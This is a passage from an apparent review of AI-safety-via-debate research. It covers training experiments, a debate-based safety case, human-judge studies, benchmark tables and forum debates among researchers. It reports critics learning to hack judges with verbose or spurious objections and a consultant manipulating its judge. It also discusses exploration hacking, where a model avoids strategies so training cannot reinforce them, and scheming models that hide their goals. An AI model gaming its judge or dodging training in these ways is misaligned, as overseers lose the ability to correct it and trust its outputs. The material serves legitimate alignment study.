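This is better evidence for debate than the weak-judge study found on closed tasks, and an inference-only test could not have produced it, because the benefit emerged during training. It is also relevant to the two mildly negative signs. Adding a rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Training the critic also seemed to matter, since a fixed critic did no better than no critic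 in preliminary runs. That conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's results, but the two teams used different models and tasks, so it is still unclear whether the critic needs to learn.

However, the critic learned to attack correct solutions even when its prompt told it to confirm them, often by quibbling over the wording of the problem. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured verbose arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues concluded that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also described a similar experiment by another team, in which the generator's accuracy rose while the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

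An additional test suggests that the judge limits what debate can achieve. A critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the team rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. In a related result for prompted debates, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

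The team also instructed some generators to give wrong answers. During training, these models came to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because that was the easier way to win. This is mildly reassuring about debaters that start out dishonest, but a prompt is much easier to override than a goal a model has learned.

### What a safety argument would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. It rests on four claims:

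1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because the developer continues the debate training.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Training experiments bear mainly on the first two. To see whether learning had settled, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues matched generators and critics from different stages of training. Win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of the training, with no clear sign of the cycling that worried Irving and colleagues in 2018. This is evidence of a local equilibrium, in which small changes no longer help, but it doesn't rule out a better strategy that the models never tried during training. Buhl and colleagues worry most about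 exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it, and they know of no robust way to rule it out.

The second claim is further from having support. In DeepMind's unrestricted game, the critic's best strategy was to exploit the judge, so reaching an equilibrium would not have been enough. The safety case also requires a protocol in which obfuscated arguments do not win. Buhl and colleagues hope a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, will meet this requirement, but Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, could not get it to produce honest play in a small test with one-billion-parameter models.

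The claim also depends on human judgement, because the judge in the safety case is a model that simulates people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 human participants. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, and each participant in the debate condition answered one question before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy did not improve accuracy. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant.

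People seem able to learn from debates between prompted models, but they still chose the wrong answer more than 40% of the time, and the debaters had not been trained to exploit human judges. A simulated judge would also have to reproduce human judgement without adding systematic errors of its own. In 2024, DeepMind planned to train judges to be better stand-ins for people, but its 2026 experiment used a publicly available model as the judge, without further training.

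## How alignment researchers discussed the study

The weak-judge study received little public discussion, mainly on the Alignment Forum and the related site LessWrong. The announcement drew 18 comments from a handful of people, including some of the study's authors, and most of the comments were part of one long argument between two commenters. These exchanges, and a few in neighbouring threads, show what some engaged researchers thought, but they are far too few to represent the field.

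### Whether the closed-task results count against debate

In February 2024, five months before the study appeared, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt complained that Khan and colleagues had claimed too much in their abstract, since their experiment only tested debates about passages hidden from the judge. Greenblatt would have preferred a test of unequal ability, such as physics questions put to a much weaker judge, with the judge's unaided answers as the baseline. But Greenblatt doubted that the models of the time allowed a fair test, because only the most powerful could follow a debate, and those were too close to the debaters in ability for much of an effect to show.

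Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, agreed that debate needed testing on other tasks. The team's own trials without hidden text had failed, but they had lasted only a few weeks, and Valentine considered the failure weak evidence. Valentine thought GPT-5 would allow a better test, in which it debated in front of a GPT-4 judge on tasks where GPT-5 alone did much better than GPT-4. If the debates did not raise GPT-4's accuracy, Valentine would become less confident in debate.

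In the weak-judge study, Kenton and colleagues ran something close to this test and found little or no gain. But Valentine also thought a useful judge had to be roughly as capable as GPT-4. Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to two weaker judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. They also did not single out questions on which the debater was far better than the judge. By Valentine's standard, then, the result is only weak evidence against debate.

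Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, called the closed-task results "a little bit disappointing" in the October 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Michael attributed them to current models not being very good at either judging or debating. Making debate competitive would probably take many people and as much investment as companies already put into training on human feedback. Only the few organisations that can afford this could then run the decisive experiments.

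One smaller experiment supports the view that judges need training. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability* used closed questions with ten options, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick the most plausible wrong option for one debater to defend. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini judges trained with debates were each about 6 percentage points more accurate than judges trained on the same questions without debates. The weak-judge study had used untrained judges and randomly chosen wrong options, either of which might have hurt debate. This experiment changed both, so it doesn't show which mattered.

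Another reader asked whether the models had already seen the test questions in their training data, which could hide a benefit from debate. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had probably not checked this in any depth, but that leakage could not be the main cause because no protocol came near 100% accuracy. This rules out the models having memorised every question, but partial leakage could still shrink the average gain. If a judge has memorised half the answers, debate can help only with the other half. The team member suspected that the choice of prompts had a larger effect, and an experiment two years later showed that this effect can be large.

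### New tests on code, logic and mathematics

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), returned to closed tasks with newer models. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether the solution was correct and argued for its view. A weaker judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

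The baseline was open consultancy, a fairer comparison than the assigned kind. The proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic.

The team scored judges by macro-F1. For right solutions,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of right ones it rejects. The same formula with the classes swapped gives an F1 for wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose that 60.8% of solutions are right and a judge accepts all of them. Its accuracy is 60.8%, but its F1 is 0.756 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

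In June 2026 the team rewrote the post and added mathematics problems. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 from this version of *When does debate help a weak judge*. In the "solution only" column, the judge sees the problem and the proposed solution but no arguments, which is the nearest equivalent to direct answering.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
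| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
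| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairings and made no significant difference for the other two. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, the three gains are 15 to 19 points. The Gemini pairing comes closest to the test Valentine described, because the debater solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5%. The maths results are less encouraging. The team counts the gpt-oss pairing as a success there, but its judge did just as well with no arguments, so debate only undid the harm caused by the consultant's one-sided defence.

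The team's explanation is that the critic must be a better classifier than the unaided judge, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two pairings that failed on code, the critic was essentially no better than the unaided judge. When the team reviewed correct verdicts in the three successful pairings, the judge had done its own checking in at least 91% of those that followed a full debate. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. With a critic present, it tended to summarise the arguments instead.

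Two of the team's programming examples show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's code rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the code. When the critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge tested *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the sum had to be at least 5, and rejected the code. In the other example, a gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrongly said the program had a special case for zero, and dismissed the objection. Gemini 1.5 Pro similarly ignored correct objections in the weak-judge study's logic debates.

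The rewritten post weakens the second part of the explanation. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which accounts for some of the drop. But the team concluded that much of debate's benefit likely comes from the critic's better judgement, which the judge mostly accepts without checking. The earlier finding that successful judges check for themselves could not have revealed this, because it covered only correct verdicts.

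Michael raised two objections in the comments. One was that macro-F1 is higher when a judge divides its verdicts evenly, which might inflate debate's scores. When half the solutions are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 if it accepts half of them and about 0.40 if it accepts 90%. The team replied that for the larger Qwen pairing on code, random guessing at the judges' actual acceptance rates would give 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, which accounts for about one point of the 14-point difference. Plain accuracy also rose with debate, by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for Qwen, so the objection is largely answered.

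Michael's other objection was that a critic free to agree with the proposer is not an adversary, and that the set-up looked more like an elaborate grading system than a debate. The team agreed that its debates were not adversarial and said it hoped to train models in both adversarial and non-adversarial games. This objection is the more serious of the two, especially if judges mostly adopt the critic's verdict. The 2018 argument for debate relies on each side having an incentive to expose the other's lies, and a critic that reports its honest opinion does not test that incentive.

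The size of the gains is also uncertain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that with a simpler prompt for the judge, the larger Qwen pairing's gain on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because consultancy improved while debate did not. The judge and critic always came from the same developer and may share blind spots. Months earlier, in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, in a format that let participants choose their positions. The recent successes make the weak-judge study's closed-task result look less like a general limit on debate than it did in 2024, but they depend on the models, the prompt and the format.

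### What open consultancy should measure

Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy in March 2024, noticed that on closed tasks in the weak-judge study's first version, the weaker judges scored only about as well with an honest consultant as they did alone. They could have matched the consultant's score by accepting all its answers. Roger thought they might be too suspicious to benefit from good advice.

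One of the study's authors went back to the code and found that it had selected the "open" transcripts by the weak judge's own answer instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, so the consultant was defending what the judge already believed. After the correction, the weaker judges scored about as well in open consultancy as Gemini 1.5 Pro did alone, and better than they did in open debate. Judges still accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers in open debate. The team replaced the plots on the forum on 11 July 2024, three days after the announcement, and issued a corrected version of the paper the next day.

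Roger also wanted something different from the protocol than Bulian and his colleagues did. He saw open consultancy as a way to get a model to reveal what it believes, and thought people could trust the consultant once training had made it honest. He did not think the protocol was meant to catch the model's own mistakes, so he was not surprised that judges did badly when the consultant was wrong. Bulian and his colleagues were interested in the feedback a consultant would receive during training, which comes from the judge's verdict. Roger accepted that the judge's accuracy was closer to what matters in training, though still not the same thing.

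Roger most wanted an experiment that would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible while letting it choose its side. It might learn to argue for what it believes or for whichever answer is easier to defend. A stricter version would add a small reward for bad answers. If the consultant stayed honest even then, its honesty would reflect a strong incentive rather than luck. Roger also suggested an easier approximation, in which the consultant drafts eight arguments for each answer and submits the one the judge finds most convincing. The authors said they planned similar experiments. DeepMind's 2026 training run without a critic resembled Roger's proposal, since the model chose its own answer and learned to manipulate the judge, but the run did not establish whether the model argued for answers it believed were wrong.

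A commentator who featured the study in a LessWrong post was more pessimistic about the results, arguing that a weak judge scores best by trusting Gemini 1.5 Pro because the model is not trying to deceive anyone. On this reading, the study shows how hard it is for a judge to do better than trusting the stronger model, a strategy that fails when the model is deceptive, which is when the judge matters most. One of the authors called this too strong, since the results were mixed and the models had not been trained to debate, and said that in theory a judge should be able to do better than trust.

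The commentator also objected to the amount of computation, citing an estimate that a debate takes eight to ten times as much as a direct question. The author replied that the extra computation is needed only during training, since users don't have to run the debate afterwards.

### Whether debate research reduces risk

The longest exchange was about whether anyone should do this kind of research. Collman, in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, asked for the argument that work on debate makes people safer on balance. Collman expected that before debate produced a method that works, it would produce one that seems to work and then fails catastrophically. Collman was worried about risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safety measure makes them feel safer. If debate fixes the failures that researchers can see but not deeper ones, AI companies and governments may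 continue when they would otherwise have stopped.

Rohin Shah, one of the study's authors, replied that the risk compensation argument would count against nearly all alignment work. Shah said that safety engineers in other fields have mostly ignored risk compensation and still reduced harm, and doubted that the designers of seat belts had spent much time on it. Shah therefore thought that an argument against most past safety work must be wrong somewhere. Shah also distinguished risk compensation from opportunity cost, in which a weak safety measure makes people less willing to adopt a stronger one. Shah thought that effect was small too, because companies would develop more powerful systems at much the same speed even if all work on building safe AI stopped tomorrow.

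Collman accepted the point about other fields but argued that AI is different because engineers can build AI systems without understanding them, and a single failure could be impossible to recover from. The usual cycle of accidents and corrections may therefore not be available, and perceived risk could fall much further than actual risk. An earlier complaint about Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* gives a small example of how this might happen. A reader had asked them to change the title, fearing that people in AI governance would take it as a general finding. The weak-judge study later found a much weaker effect on other tasks.

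The two also disagreed about the alternatives. Collman preferred research that starts from worst-case assumptions, such as efforts to write formal safety specifications that an AI system would provably meet. Even if such research failed, it might show how far researchers are from a solution. Shah put the chance that developers would soon build transformative AI to the strictest such specifications at far below 1%, and the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research at below 5%. Collman did not dispute the low odds, but the two disagreed about how badly the world needs these stronger measures.

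Collman thought disaster was very likely without impressive international coordination, whatever technical work researchers could realistically finish in time. Shah agreed that, if so, much technical research, including debate, would look harmful because it weakens the case for coordination. But Shah rejected Collman's assumption, thought technical work could reduce the danger by itself, and ended the discussion there. Collman's objection is therefore only partly about debate. In a later exchange with the researcher Richard Ngo, Collman confirmed believing that most technical safety work does more harm than good in expectation.

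Another commenter, Peter Barnett, asked why debate should be expected to fail. Collman answered that it did not seem to address scheming, in which a model hides its real goals and behaves well until it has a chance to act on them. Roger disagreed, arguing that a scheming debater would still have to be as convincing as it could on most questions, because training removes behaviour that loses debates. He thought debate was probably good enough against schemers slightly more intelligent than people, provided that mistakes on single questions were not disastrous and that training explored the model's possible strategies well. Exploration hacking, Buhl and colleagues' main worry, would break the second condition. Roger suggested training models to sabotage research and seeing whether the safeguards catch them, an experiment that could help settle whether debate works against schemers, though not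 the wider dispute.

### Whether a judge can follow a much abler debater

In a thread under DeepMind's 2024 summary of its safety work, a commenter called bhauth questioned whether debate can work when the judge lacks the concepts needed to assess the arguments. In bhauth's example, an inventor presents a box that supposedly produces electricity forever, and a boss has to judge between the inventor and an employee. The employee says that perpetual motion is impossible, but the boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs in a device, the box powers it for a while, and the boss is impressed. Without concepts such as energy and entropy, bhauth argued, no practical number of experiments would establish the general principle.

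Shah replied that your boss does not need to understand the whole argument. You could divide it into smaller claims, such as that scientists have tested the principle many times and that the tests overwhelmingly support it. The inventor has to dispute at least one, and the debate continues on that claim alone until it reaches something your boss can check. Cross-examination would also help. The two debaters are copies of the same model, so the one defending the box could be asked about perpetual motion in another context, where it might well say that such machines are impossible, whereas an honest debater would give the same answer every time.

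The participant bhauth asked what happens if the judge asks "What is energy?" and cannot follow any explanation. Shah did not expect such a wide gap if time and explanation were unlimited, and wanted developers to keep the gap small by moving up in stages, with each judge only somewhat less capable than the debaters. According to bhauth, differences in intelligence between people already create gaps of this kind. Shah answered that human arguments are far shorter than the process debate allows. Another participant suggested adding noise to a strong model's internal activity to create judges at any intermediate level of ability. In response, bhauth said this might not help either, because a model's abilities can change abruptly even when its overall capability rises smoothly.

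Neither side had experimental evidence, and the weak-judge study doesn't provide any. Its logic debates suggest, though, that a judge can fail to use a good argument even when the debaters are no more capable than the judge.
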